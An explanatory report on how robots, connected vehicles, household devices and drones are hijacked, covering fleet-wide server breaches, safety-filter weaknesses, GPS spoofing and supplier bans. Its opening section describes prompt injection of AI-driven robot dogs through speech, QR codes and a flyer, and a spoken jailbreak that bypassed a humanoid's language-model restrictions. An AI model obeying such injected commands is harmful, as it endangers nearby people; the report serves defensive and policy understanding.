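### Talking to the robot

An attacker may not need a backdoor if the robot follows any spoken or written instructions it picks up. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model treats information about the world as an order. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes research in which AI systems that control vehicles and robots treated words on signs, posters or other objects as orders.

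In August 2026, a team called BT6 showed at Black Hat, a security conference in the United States, that a Unitree Go2 robot dog could be manipulated through its microphone and camera. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team did not break into the controller, steal a password or change the robot's software. Two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model chose the dog's actions, and phrases spoken nearby could push it toward more aggressive behavior. In another test, the dog read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump.

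BT6 also searched the dog's built-in software and found a command that turns off obstacle avoidance and a function whose name suggests it is for attacking people. It is unclear from Antipov's account what that function does when it runs, and a Go2 is a fairly small machine. But the manufacturer made an attacker's job easier by leaving such functions within the AI model's reach.

For a demonstration in Taiwan, the security company VicOne trained a robot dog to raise its fists at a picture of a boxer and make a heart shape at a picture of a smiling woman. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a researcher then held a conference flyer with large, bold words about combat and hostility in front of the woman's picture. The dog raised its fists, as it had been trained to do for the boxer.

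None of these accounts gives a success rate for the robot dogs, so they show only that the attack can work. The underlying problem is difficult, though, because a home robot has to listen to people and a delivery robot has to read signs. A robot that ignored all speech and text would be safe from this attack but not very useful. The designer has to make the model distinguish its owner's orders from a stranger's, and from words on a wall, when they all come through the same camera and microphone.

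Attackers can also reach a robot's controller through speech. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in Germany in December 2025, described an attack on a Unitree humanoid that began with one spoken or typed sentence. The sentence bypassed the restrictions on the robot's language model, and the researchers then took full control of the robot's computer. Telling the model to refuse harmful requests is therefore a poor last line of defense. Surve and colleagues found that attacks through a robot's interactions with people are well documented, but tested defenses against them are scarce.

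### What a safety filter computes

A safety filter is supposed to catch dangerous movements wherever they come from. It sits between the software that proposes a movement and the motors that carry it out. If the proposed movement keeps every part of the robot far enough from obstacles, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, it searches for the most similar movement that satisfies its safety rule.

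Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, showed that a person can defeat this protection by making ordinary requests. Their argument depends on how the rule works. The filter calculates a safety index, φ, which is positive when the robot is too close to an obstacle or approaching it too fast. With a single obstacle, the index can be

φ = d_min − d − k·v

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the required distance, v the speed at which the distance is growing (negative if the arm is approaching), and k a setting that decides how much speed counts. In one common design, whenever φ is positive, the filter picks the movement u closest to the proposed movement u_ref, by minimizing ‖u − u_ref‖², while φ falls at a rate of at least η. Bao and colleagues call η the escape rate. The movement also has to be one that the motors can deliver.

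The weak point is that φ can fall while the arm is still moving toward the obstacle. Requiring φ to fall at rate η means requiring v + k·a ≥ η, where a is the acceleration away from the obstacle. An arm that brakes hard enough satisfies this even though v is still negative. If the arm approaches at speed w when the filter steps in, and the filter enforces exactly the minimum, the arm travels a further

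k × [w − η ln(1 + w/η)]

before it turns back.

Suppose an arm is 5 cm from a shelf and approaching it at 0.5 m/s, with k = 0.2 seconds. If η is 0.1 m/s, the arm needs 6.4 cm to turn around, so it hits the shelf even though the filter works as designed. If η is 0.3 m/s, it needs 4.1 cm and misses by 9 mm.

A high escape rate η helps only if the motors are strong enough. The arm must initially brake at (η + w)/k, which is 4 m/s² when η is 0.3 and 7.5 m/s² when η is 1. If the arm can brake at only 5 m/s² in its current pose, the filter finds no movement that satisfies its rule when η is above 0.5. The usable settings then run from about 0.2 to 0.5. In a pose where the arm can brake at only 3 m/s², no setting works.

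Those numbers are invented, but Bao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated humanoid moving its arm past an obstacle. Raising the escape rate stopped one of their attacks, but raising it further made the attack work again. The part of the arm closest to the obstacle had changed from the wrist to the elbow, which the motors had less control over.

Several obstacles make the problem harder, because moving the wrist away from one may push the elbow toward another. Some filters relax the rule when they cannot meet it, so they always produce a movement, but that movement may cause a collision. All the designs in the study plan only the next step, so they can accept a movement that is safe now but leads to a position with no safe move left.

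### An attack made of ordinary requests

The attacker has to find a request that puts the robot in such a position. Suppose a hospital robot is taking medicine to a patient and a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water on the way. The robot can deliver the medicine safely if it goes straight there, and it can fetch the water safely. But fetching the water leaves its arm in a different pose, and the robot collides with something when it resumes the delivery. Bao and colleagues call this a goal insertion attack. They count an attack only if the original task succeeds alone, the added task succeeds, and the original task then fails.

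The team first tested seven filters in simulation, with one obstacle at a time, and found a successful attack on each. For each filter, it then randomly picked one successful attack that involved only the upper body and a stationary obstacle, and repeated it on a real Unitree G1. All seven filters failed again. In the case the paper describes in detail, the robot's arm reached its target without touching the obstacle when it moved there directly, but hit the obstacle when it went through the added point.

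The researchers also built a program to search for harmful requests. It tries possible targets in a simulator and concentrates on the areas where earlier attempts caused collisions or near misses. With the same number of trials, it found 3,277 attacks, 1.86 times as many as the 1,760 found by random guessing. The results don't support the figure of three times in the paper's abstract. A search took about an hour on average on an Apple computer.

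Random guessing also succeeded in more than a third of its trials, but the team had chosen these scenarios because they were vulnerable, and it says it cannot estimate how common such scenarios are. The attacker in the study also knew the filter's exact settings, the position of every obstacle and the robot's next task. A real attacker could learn the settings by buying the same model of robot and reverse-engineering its software, but would find it harder to know exactly where the furniture will be in a busy ward. The study left out the errors that a robot makes in judging its own position.

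The simplest countermeasure is to stop users from inserting requests into a job the robot has already scheduled. This makes the robot less efficient but the attack much harder to time. A complete solution would need a filter that looks further ahead and keeps the robot out of any position it can't leave safely. Building such a filter for a machine with dozens of joints remains an open research problem.

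### Defects that leave the factory

A hijacked factory can also do harm through the products it makes, even if no machine on the factory floor moves dangerously. In *dr0wned* (2016), Sofia Belikovetsky and colleagues sabotaged a 3D-printed propeller for a small drone. They used a malicious file to break into the computer that held the design, then altered the design to add hidden gaps where the blades met the hub. The propeller looked normal from the outside, but it broke within a couple of minutes of flight and the drone crashed.

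The attack did not touch the drone's own software, and a cage or an emergency stop on the printer would not have prevented it. Quarta's calibration attack could have a similar result if the misplaced weld held up a car seat or a crane. Someone who had never been near the factory would be hurt weeks or years later, and the fault would at first look like poor workmanship.

Quality control catches some sabotaged parts. Suppose an attacker spoils one part in 200, and the factory breaks 20 parts from each large batch to test their strength. All 20 would be sound about 90% of the time (0.995^20), so most batches would pass, and a batch of 10,000 would contain around 50 defective parts. Scanning every part would catch many more, and makers of critical aircraft parts often inspect each one, but that would cost too much for a cheap bracket or a toy.

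An attacker who hides a defect in a part is hard to detect but can't easily predict who will buy the part, when it will break, or whether it will break at all. Hidden defects are therefore poorly suited to killing a particular person and more plausible as a way to damage a product's reputation or an enemy's stock of equipment. The propeller experiment proves only that tampering with a computer file can lead to a crash.

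### What the flaw counts show

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first figures, which run to November 16.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed flaws: attacker can work over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
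| Robot flaws: attacker needs a network but no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws: could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgment | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required an attacker to touch the hardware. In AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix, so robot makers appear to be well behind in fixing theirs.

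The database counts published flaws, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of robots are open to anyone on the internet. A flaw may affect only a discontinued toy, or thousands of machines in use. Researchers tend to study robots they can afford, which may be why Unitree's names come up so often. Makers may have quietly repaired some of the flaws that have no confirmed fix. The group's own assessment classed 81 flaws as safety-related, which doesn't mean that attacks using them have injured anyone. VicOne, which helped build the database, sells robot security.

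The gap in fixes is the most worrying figure, even if the true gap is smaller, because owners can't install updates that makers haven't released. The gap is consistent with the Vision 60 case. Differences between makers also matter. Surve and colleagues scored the security of three humanoids (Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit), and the results ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

### Stops that no program controls

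Factories have long had safeguards against failures in a robot's software, and these work against many attacks too. A hard-wired emergency stop is a button in the circuit that powers the motors, so pressing it cuts the power, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. An interlock is a switch on the cage door in the same kind of circuit, so opening the door stops the arm. In Quarta's scenario, an intruder who has falsified the screen still can't keep the motors running when the worker opens the door.

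These protections have to be separate from the software. The Triton attackers could tamper with the refinery's safety system because it was programmable. Collaborative robots, arms that work beside people without a cage, have the same problem. They usually stop when they sense too much resistance, but software sets the threshold. In *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017), Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive showed that an attacker on the network could change the safety limits of arms made by Universal Robots. A small motor or a slipping clutch can limit force in a way that is much harder to hack, but it also limits what the robot can lift.

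Robots that move around lose several of these protections. A cage with a door switch can't protect people from a robot that has to walk among them. A stop button on the robot's back only helps if someone can reach it, which is dangerous when the robot is holding a knife. A wireless button works from a distance, but it depends on a radio link that the attacker may control. On the Vision 60, the attacker could use the emergency stop and lock out the intended operator. Designers can make a robot stop whenever it loses the signal, but then anyone with a jammer can stop it.

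A wheeled robot on a level floor brakes or rolls to a halt when its power is cut, but a humanoid falls over. If the center of mass of a 35 kg robot drops by 0.6 meters, the fall releases about 35 × 9.8 × 0.6 = 206 joules, roughly three times the robot's kinetic energy at a brisk walk. Cutting the power may still be better than letting the robot attack someone with a kitchen knife, but not if it is standing over a child or at the top of a staircase.

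Bao and colleagues therefore want emergency stops that adapt to the situation, for example by choosing a safe way for the robot to come to rest. But a robot needs working software to keep its balance as it crouches, and an intruder may have taken over that software. One possible answer is a second, very simple computer with its own sensors and no network connection, used only to lower the robot to the ground. It would serve the same purpose as the second thermometer on the tank, although keeping a falling humanoid off the people around it is much harder than shutting a steam valve.

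## How can one breach reach a whole fleet of vehicles or robots?

A breach of connected cars or household robots can spread further than a breach of a single robot arm because the same servers send commands to thousands or millions of machines. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into such servers. They usually tested these methods on only one or two machines, so the large numbers in these cases are for machines they could have reached, far more than they hijacked.

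### What the machines share

The machines in a fleet usually share a back end, an update channel, keys and software, and an attacker gains something different by controlling each of these.

An attacker who breaches the back end can send any command that the designers built in. With a car, the attacker can usually locate it, unlock it and start the engine, but can't steer it unless the maker built in remote steering. The attacker loses access once the company fixes the vulnerability.

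The update channel gives an intruder more power, because new software can make a machine do anything its motors allow and can remove the checks that would have prevented it. The changes also stay in the machines after the company has locked the intruder out.

When machines share a key, an attacker who takes one apart may gain access to all of them. Activant Capital points out that every Unitree robot with the Bluetooth flaw disclosed in 2025 had the same built-in key, so a key taken from one robot worked on the others. The attacker still has to get a message to each machine.

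Machines that run identical software share its flaws, even when nothing connects them. At least 2.2 million American cars have an anti-theft device that lets a thief unlock the doors or immobilize the engine over Bluetooth, according to UC San Diego. But the thief has to stand within about five yards of the car, so they would have to approach each one separately. The company that sells the device released a patch in July 2026.

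### A hundred a year, or a million at once

Suppose a maker has a million vehicles on the road, and hackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaching each one in a given year, independently of the others. On average, they take over 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 vehicles a year. Now suppose hackers can get in only through one shared server, which they have the same yearly chance of breaching. The expected loss is still 100 vehicles a year, because there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all million at once.

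Losses in a given year differ greatly between the two cases. With independent breaches, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 10, so almost every year has between 70 and 130 losses. With the shared server, 9,999 years in 10,000 have no losses, and the remaining year has a million.

Police, hospitals and insurers can cope with two hijacked cars a week, but an attack on a million cars at once could overwhelm them. Private cars are parked roughly 95% of the time, so about 50,000 of the million would be moving. If 1% of those crashed, there would be 500 crashes within minutes, more than any emergency service plans to handle at once. The 1% is made up for illustration, and many attacks would cause no crashes.

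A good safety record is weak evidence that this risk is low. A company with a shared server has only about a 0.01% chance of a breach each year, or 0.1% over ten years, so it will almost certainly look safer than a rival that loses 100 cars a year. But across fifty such companies over twenty years, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or nearly 10%.

The odds needn't be equal in practice. If a break-in costs an attacker $1 million, a single car is hardly ever worth it, but a server that opens a million cars is worth breaching if each car yields just over $1. The maker can also concentrate its defenses, since spending $10 per car provides $10 million to secure the server. In theory, this could make a shared server much harder to breach than a car, though the known cases give little reason to expect it.

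### From a Jeep to the staff website

The best-known hijacking of a car exploited a flaw in software that many vehicles shared. In July 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee on a highway near St. Louis while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. They reached its entertainment system over Sprint's mobile network and used it to send commands to the parts that drive the car. They cut power to the wheels on the highway and later disabled the brakes at low speed in a parking lot. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), they estimated that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles had the flaw.

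Sprint blocked the connection inside its network, which protected all those vehicles at once. Fiat Chrysler also recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners a USB stick with the repair.

More recent researchers have mostly targeted the websites that employees and dealers use to manage cars. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) describes a Swedish university study that found more than a third of software flaws in connected cars come from outside apps, websites and cloud services. In November 2024, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah got into an administration panel for Subaru's connected-car service, Starlink (unrelated to the satellites). According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, they could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could pick out a car by its license plate number. When they unlocked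 a friend's Subaru, she received no alert, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Hack in Mom's Subaru Starlink 4 Remote Control, Location, Personal Data* (2025). Subaru fixed the flaw the next day.

In 2025, Eaton Zveare found that he could create an administrator account on the dealer website of another carmaker, which he did not name. He used it to transfer a consenting friend's car to a new owner's account, then tracked, unlocked and started the car from the phone app. According to SecurityWeek, he believes the attack would have worked on any model since 2012 with a standard communications module. Mexico Business News' *API Flaws in Automaker Portal Expose Data, Enable Car Control* reports that the carmaker found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw before him.

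Shah and Curry worked together again in July 2026, targeting the maker of Shah's own car. *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026) describes an internal staff tool that anyone could find on the internet. The tool could link a car to its owner's account but could not control the car. To control cars, they needed access to the system that confirms customers' identities, because the cars accept commands from anyone whose identity it confirms. The company had put filters in front of this system, but had also left administrator passwords for it in code that its websites sent to every visitor. According to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, hackers could remotely unlock and start all connected vehicles from two carmakers until the companies fixed the flaws.

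None of the three website flaws let the researchers control the brakes or steering of a moving car. Subaru's "stop" command is presumably the ordinary app function that turns off an engine someone has started remotely. An attacker could have used these websites to steal cars and stalk their owners, but to cause crashes they would also have needed a way to get from the communications module to the driving controls, like the one Miller and Valasek found.

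The one malicious case involving a substantial number of cars dates from 2010 and was far cruder. A former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to get into the dealer's system for immobilizing cars when buyers fell behind on their payments. According to *Wired*, he worked through a list of about 1,100 customers and disabled more than 100 cars or set off their horns. The system could not stop a running car, so drivers were stranded but not in danger on the road.

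### Vacuum cleaners and a talking toy

Household robots are physically much weaker than cars, but they show how one missing check can expose a whole fleet. In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers accepted his vacuum's ownership token as valid for nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He could have watched through their cameras. In a test described in Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), he used a serial number to find a journalist's vacuum and produced an accurate map of the house.

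The Shark vacuum flaw was similar but affected far more machines. Each vacuum holds a digital certificate, a file that identifies it to the maker's cloud service. A researcher who goes by tokay0 took a vacuum apart and found that its certificate also let him send commands to other Shark vacuums. The servers checked the vacuum's identity but did not properly limit what it could do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he saw 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud in 24 hours. Of those devices, 673,816 answered a probe in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands. He took control only of vacuums he had bought.

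An attacker needed physical access to a vacuum to extract the certificate, but could buy one for that purpose and do everything else remotely, as Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the problem on its servers on July 20, one week after tokay0 published it and more than four months after he had reported it to the company. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

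In October 2026, Azdoufal gained access to another fleet, apparently every active Eiliko, a talking robot toy from the company Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how he changed the memory and responses of one robot that a reporter had bought. It told her that her parents had died in a car crash and that the Earth was flat. Some safeguards still worked, and the toy advised her against getting into a stranger's car when she asked, but in a later test it gave her abusive commands. Although the toy can barely move, a child could get hurt by doing what it suggests. Azdoufal said an attacker could have altered all 68,000 robots at once, which seems likely given his access, but he didn't try it. The company's records included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

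| Case | Machines within reach | Machines actually controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Austin car dealer, 2010 (malicious) | About 1,100 cars | More than 100 |
| Jeep, 2015 | An estimated 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles | The researchers' own Jeep |
| Subaru, 2024 | Connected cars in three countries | A friend's car |
| Unnamed carmaker's dealer site, 2025 | Most models since 2012, in Zveare's view | A friend's car |
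| DJI Romo, 2026 | Nearly 7,000 vacuums | Azdoufal's own; he also mapped a journalist's home |
| Shark, 2026 | 673,816 devices that answered a probe | The researcher's own vacuums |
| Eiliko, 2026 | About 68,000 toys | A reporter's toy |

The middle column is less certain than the right-hand one. A machine that responds to a probe might still reject a harmful command, and attacks on this scale can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a server's limit on commands per minute.

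### Driverless fleets

No attacker is publicly known to have hijacked a driverless taxi fleet. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes situations that the cars' software couldn't handle, not attacks. Frequent glitches could still help an attacker, because the operator's engineers would suspect another software fault first.

On June 28, 2022, nearly 60 driverless cars belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, stopped in San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a server, according to *Wired*. Some blocked crosswalks and other traffic. That outage was accidental, but an attacker who disabled a fleet's back end could cause a similar jam without steering any of the cars. Whether an attacker could also use the back end to make the cars hit things depends on how much the cars decide for themselves. Waymo says that its remote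 staff respond to requests from the cars but that the cars do the driving. That design would greatly limit what an attacker could do with a stolen staff login, but it would not limit one who could replace the driving software.

### When the maker is the attacker

The maker of a connected machine can reach it without breaking in, and so can a government that can give the maker orders. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, drove two electric buses into a mine, out of reach of outside signals, and examined their systems. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update the software and had access to the controls for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no remote updates.

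The tests did not show that Yutong had ever done this or planned to, and Yutong could not drive the bus remotely. Yutong said that it followed the law and used the data only for maintenance and improvements. Many other carmakers can also update their vehicles remotely. The Norwegian worry was that China's government might order a Chinese company to exploit this access in a crisis.

Makers and dealers sometimes use such powers. In 2022, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked the harvesters remotely, according to CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (2022), which relied on an unnamed contact. This was a good use of remote control, but a dealer could also use it to lock out a harvester's owner, for instance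 if their countries were at war.

Commercial disputes can have the same result. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar power equipment in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, in an incident involving a dispute between two suppliers. In Poland, hackers hired by a repair company found code in trains made by the Polish company Newag that stopped the trains from running after a stay in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility. A manufacturer in the buyer's own country can also have a motive to disable equipment.

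Stopping a bus or a harvester is less than hijacking it, but Yutong's update channel could in principle deliver software that does more than stop a bus. Ruter tested the current software, so its results don't show what a later update might contain.

### Defenses and their gaps

Makers protect updates mainly with digital signatures. The maker uses a secret key to attach a code to each update, and every machine checks the code before installing the update. This stops an intruder who can send files but doesn't have the key, but it doesn't protect against the maker itself or someone who alters the software before the maker signs it. In 2020, SolarWinds, which makes network management software, discovered that intruders had altered one of its products before it was signed. Around 18,000 customers had installed the signed update, although the intruders exploited only a small fraction of them.

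Staged updates limit the damage from a bad file. If a maker sends new software to 1% of a million cars and waits a day before sending it to the rest, an update that immediately disables the brakes reaches 10,000 cars instead of all of them. But an attacker can include a delay so that the software works normally until every car has it. Staging also slows urgent security repairs.

Giving groups of vehicles separate keys limits how many vehicles one breach can reach. Suppose the maker splits its million vehicles into 100 groups, each with its own server and keys, and each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach per year. The expected loss is 100 vehicles a year either way, but the maker now faces about a 1% annual chance of losing 10,000 vehicles instead of a 0.01% chance of losing a million. Shark's certificates worked only within one region of Amazon's cloud, which limited the reach of any one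 stolen certificate. The benefit largely disappears if all the groups run the same flawed software or one employee's login opens all of them.

A machine can also block dangerous commands. The Austin immobilizer could not stop a running car, which probably prevented accidents. *The Kinetic Responsibility* (Appel, 2026) warns that attackers who send commands through a hacked cloud service can bypass local safety interlocks entirely. Appel's company sells monitoring for such attacks. The warning is too broad because it doesn't apply to interlocks that work independently of the software, such as the door switch on a robot's cage. Even a good interlock allows commands that are normally harmless, so an attacker could still switch off every parked ambulance.

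The last resort is manual control. A bus driver can steer and brake without any server, and Ruter can disconnect a Yutong bus from the network. Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so crews have to move any that are stranded. At half an hour per taxi, 50 crews would need 20 hours to clear 2,000. Permanently disconnected machines also stop receiving security fixes, which is roughly how thousands of freezers in Europe became vulnerable.

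### Bans and product rules

The United States has responded mainly by restricting suppliers. On July 28, 2026, the telecoms regulator, the FCC, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk (FCC, 2026). New models of listed equipment can't get the approval that almost every electronic device needs before sale in the US (Constantin, 2026, *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*). The listed robots are mobile ones such as humanoids and robot dogs, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026), so the ban appears to exclude arms bolted to a factory floor.

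An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. The government body behind the decision feared that foreign firms could turn off inverters remotely, spy on Americans through robots, or "remotely commandeer" the robots. No fleet of a million robots exists yet, but a million home inverters delivering 5 kW each supply 5 GW, which is more than the sudden loss of 3 GW that the continental European grid plans for.

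The ban has large gaps. Companies can keep importing and selling approved models, and owners can keep using them, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). Foreign producers can apply for an exemption, and a separate waiver for companies that already hold approvals runs until January 1, 2029. Thompson Hine (2026) explains that a product counts as "foreign-produced" if it fails the US government's test for American-made goods, which requires enough American content as well as production in the US. The ban therefore covers a robot from an American company's factory in Mexico as well as one from Unitree.

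A Commerce Department rule published in January 2025 bans cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies controlled by China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. The rule exempts software from before March 17, 2026, as long as no such company maintains or changes it afterwards, which makes sense if the update channel is the main worry. It covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which excludes a city bus like the one in the Norwegian mine.

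The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead sets security requirements for connected products from any country. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The main duties apply from December 11, 2027, and include secure design and security updates, normally for at least five years. The act also covers cloud services that a product needs to work, so it should apply to a mistake like Shark's in products sold after the main duties take effect. The 24-hour rule would not have helped in Shark's case, because nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Cars come under separate rules on cybersecurity and software updates. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, also requires makers to protect safety controls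 against tampering.

### Do supplier bans help?

The best argument for a ban is that inspecting a product can't show whether its supplier is trustworthy. Ruter could take a bus apart and find nothing malicious, and Yutong could then send it different software. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so even a well-meaning manufacturer might have no choice. Sabotaging customers would ruin a manufacturer's export business, which is a strong deterrent in peacetime but perhaps not in a war, when that business might already be lost. Chinese companies hold about 85% of the global humanoid market, according to estimates cited in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), so a country that waits to impose a ban until it has millions of these robots will find them very expensive to replace.

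The main objection to banning suppliers is that most of the known fleet failures were ordinary mistakes, which a ban would not prevent. SharkNinja is a Massachusetts company (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*), Subaru is Japanese, and the Jeep was American. China's hackers can break into a badly protected American server without help from a Chinese manufacturer. A ban may also have commercial motives. An analyst at Morningstar told the Associated Press that it protects American developers from price competition.

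A ban could make the shared-failure problem worse. If a market split equally among ten robot makers shrinks to two equal makers, a breach at one reaches half the country's robots instead of a tenth. That could be worth accepting if the two are much more secure, but the FCC's test is where a robot comes from, and a robot can pass it while being controlled through a server as poorly secured as Shark's.

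## How are drones and drone swarms taken over or diverted?

Most drones depend on radio signals that anyone with the right transmitter can jam or imitate. An attacker may therefore not need to hack the server that a drone fleet, like a fleet of cars, can share.

Attackers can target the link that carries the pilot's commands, the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position, the ground station, or the messages drones in a group exchange. Jamming usually makes the owner lose the drone, and false satellite signals send it off course. Hacking a ground station can let the attacker command every drone the station controls. False messages within a group can cause a collision or, in theory, divert the whole group.

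### The command link

A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the pilot uses, and the drone loses the commands once the noise at its antenna is strong enough. The ratio of noise to signal is

(P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. If the pilot is 5 km away and an equally powerful jammer is 500 meters away, the noise is 100 times as strong as the commands. Jammers are therefore most effective close to the target they protect, where the pilot is far away.

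Depending on its programming, a drone that loses its link may hover, land or fly home, and many cheap attack drones simply crash.

To command a drone, an attacker has to send messages that it accepts. Many drones use a message format called MAVLink, which does not require senders to prove who they are unless the owner turns on digital signing. *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rates this weakness in PX4, a widely used autopilot program, 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Without signing, anyone with access to the link can send PX4 any message, including ones that let them run their own commands on the drone's computer.

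The rating assumes the attacker can already reach the link, which requires a compatible radio within range or a way into the operator's network. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Signing blocks the false commands but doesn't stop jamming.

The weakness has been known since at least 2014, when *Vulnerability Analysis of the MAVLink Protocol* (Marty, 2014), a thesis for the US Air Force's graduate school, presented three attacks on the same kind of link. Twelve years later, message signing was still off by default. That is a poor choice for software that, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, runs on both industrial and military drones.

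### Satellite signals, jammed and forged

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, so a signal that arrives a microsecond late makes the satellite appear 300 meters farther away than it is. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, and their signals are so faint at ground level that even a small jammer can drown them out for nearby receivers.

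Spoofing takes more skill. Civil GPS signals are unencrypted and carry no proof of origin, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explains, so a receiver can't tell a good forgery from the original. In the most careful version, the attacker first transmits copies that line up almost exactly with the real signals, then makes them slightly stronger so that the receiver follows them without any jump in its calculated position. The attacker then gradually changes the copies' timing, and the calculated position drifts away from the true one.

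On June 19, 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to divert a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to carry out the test, which Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe in *Drone Hack*. The target was a helicopter drone weighing about 4.5 kg and hovering about 18 meters above the ground. From a hilltop 620 meters away, the researchers sent signals that made the drone appear to be rising. Its autopilot compensated by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep the drone from going out of control.

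The test proved that spoofing could divert an unmodified civilian drone, but the team controlled it only briefly and crudely. Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone crash with a spoofer is not difficult, "but fine-grained control certainly is." Once the receiver follows false signals, the autopilot can no longer correct the drone's real path, so the attacker has to do it and needs to know the drone's true position to within meters at every moment.

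### Why the drone reports no fault

A drone's software predicts its next position from the last one and from its motion sensors, and can reject a GPS reading that is too far from the prediction. Suppose the limit is 5 meters and the receiver takes five readings a second. A forged signal that jumps 200 meters would fail the check. But if the signal drifts by 1 meter per second, each reading shifts by only 20 cm and passes. After ten minutes, the calculated position is 600 meters off.

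The autopilot corrects for the false position reading, so the drone ends up 600 meters off course while the operator's map shows it on course.

Accelerometers, which sense changes in speed, become less useful for catching the attack over time because their errors build up. A constant error b puts the position calculated from them alone off by ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 m/s², that is 18 meters after one minute and 1,800 meters after ten. The software therefore can't treat a 600-meter disagreement after ten minutes as proof of an attack, since the accelerometers could be wrong by three times as much.

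Other sensors help only if the software gives them enough weight. The drone at White Sands took its height from an altimeter instead of GPS. It still descended, because the software used GPS vertical speed to predict the height before correcting the prediction with the altimeter.

*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, published in 2014, distinguishes overt attacks from covert ones, in which the attacker tries to evade detection. It finds that a captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising alarms.

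### Iran and the RQ-170

Six months before the Texas test, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealth drone that the CIA had been using for surveillance. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the link to the American operators, which switched the drone to autopilot. He said they then forged GPS signals so that it landed in northeastern Iran as if landing at its base in Afghanistan. According to him, the drone's underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few meters.

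The story is at least coherent. If the drone could land itself, the attackers only had to shift its calculated position by the distance between the two places and find flat ground at the right height. They didn't need fine control of its flight.

But there are good reasons to doubt the claim. American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted it in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). Shepard and colleagues called it "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are very hard to forge. They noted that an attacker might get around the encryption by jamming those signals, if the drone then switched to civil GPS. No public evidence shows that the drone made this switch.

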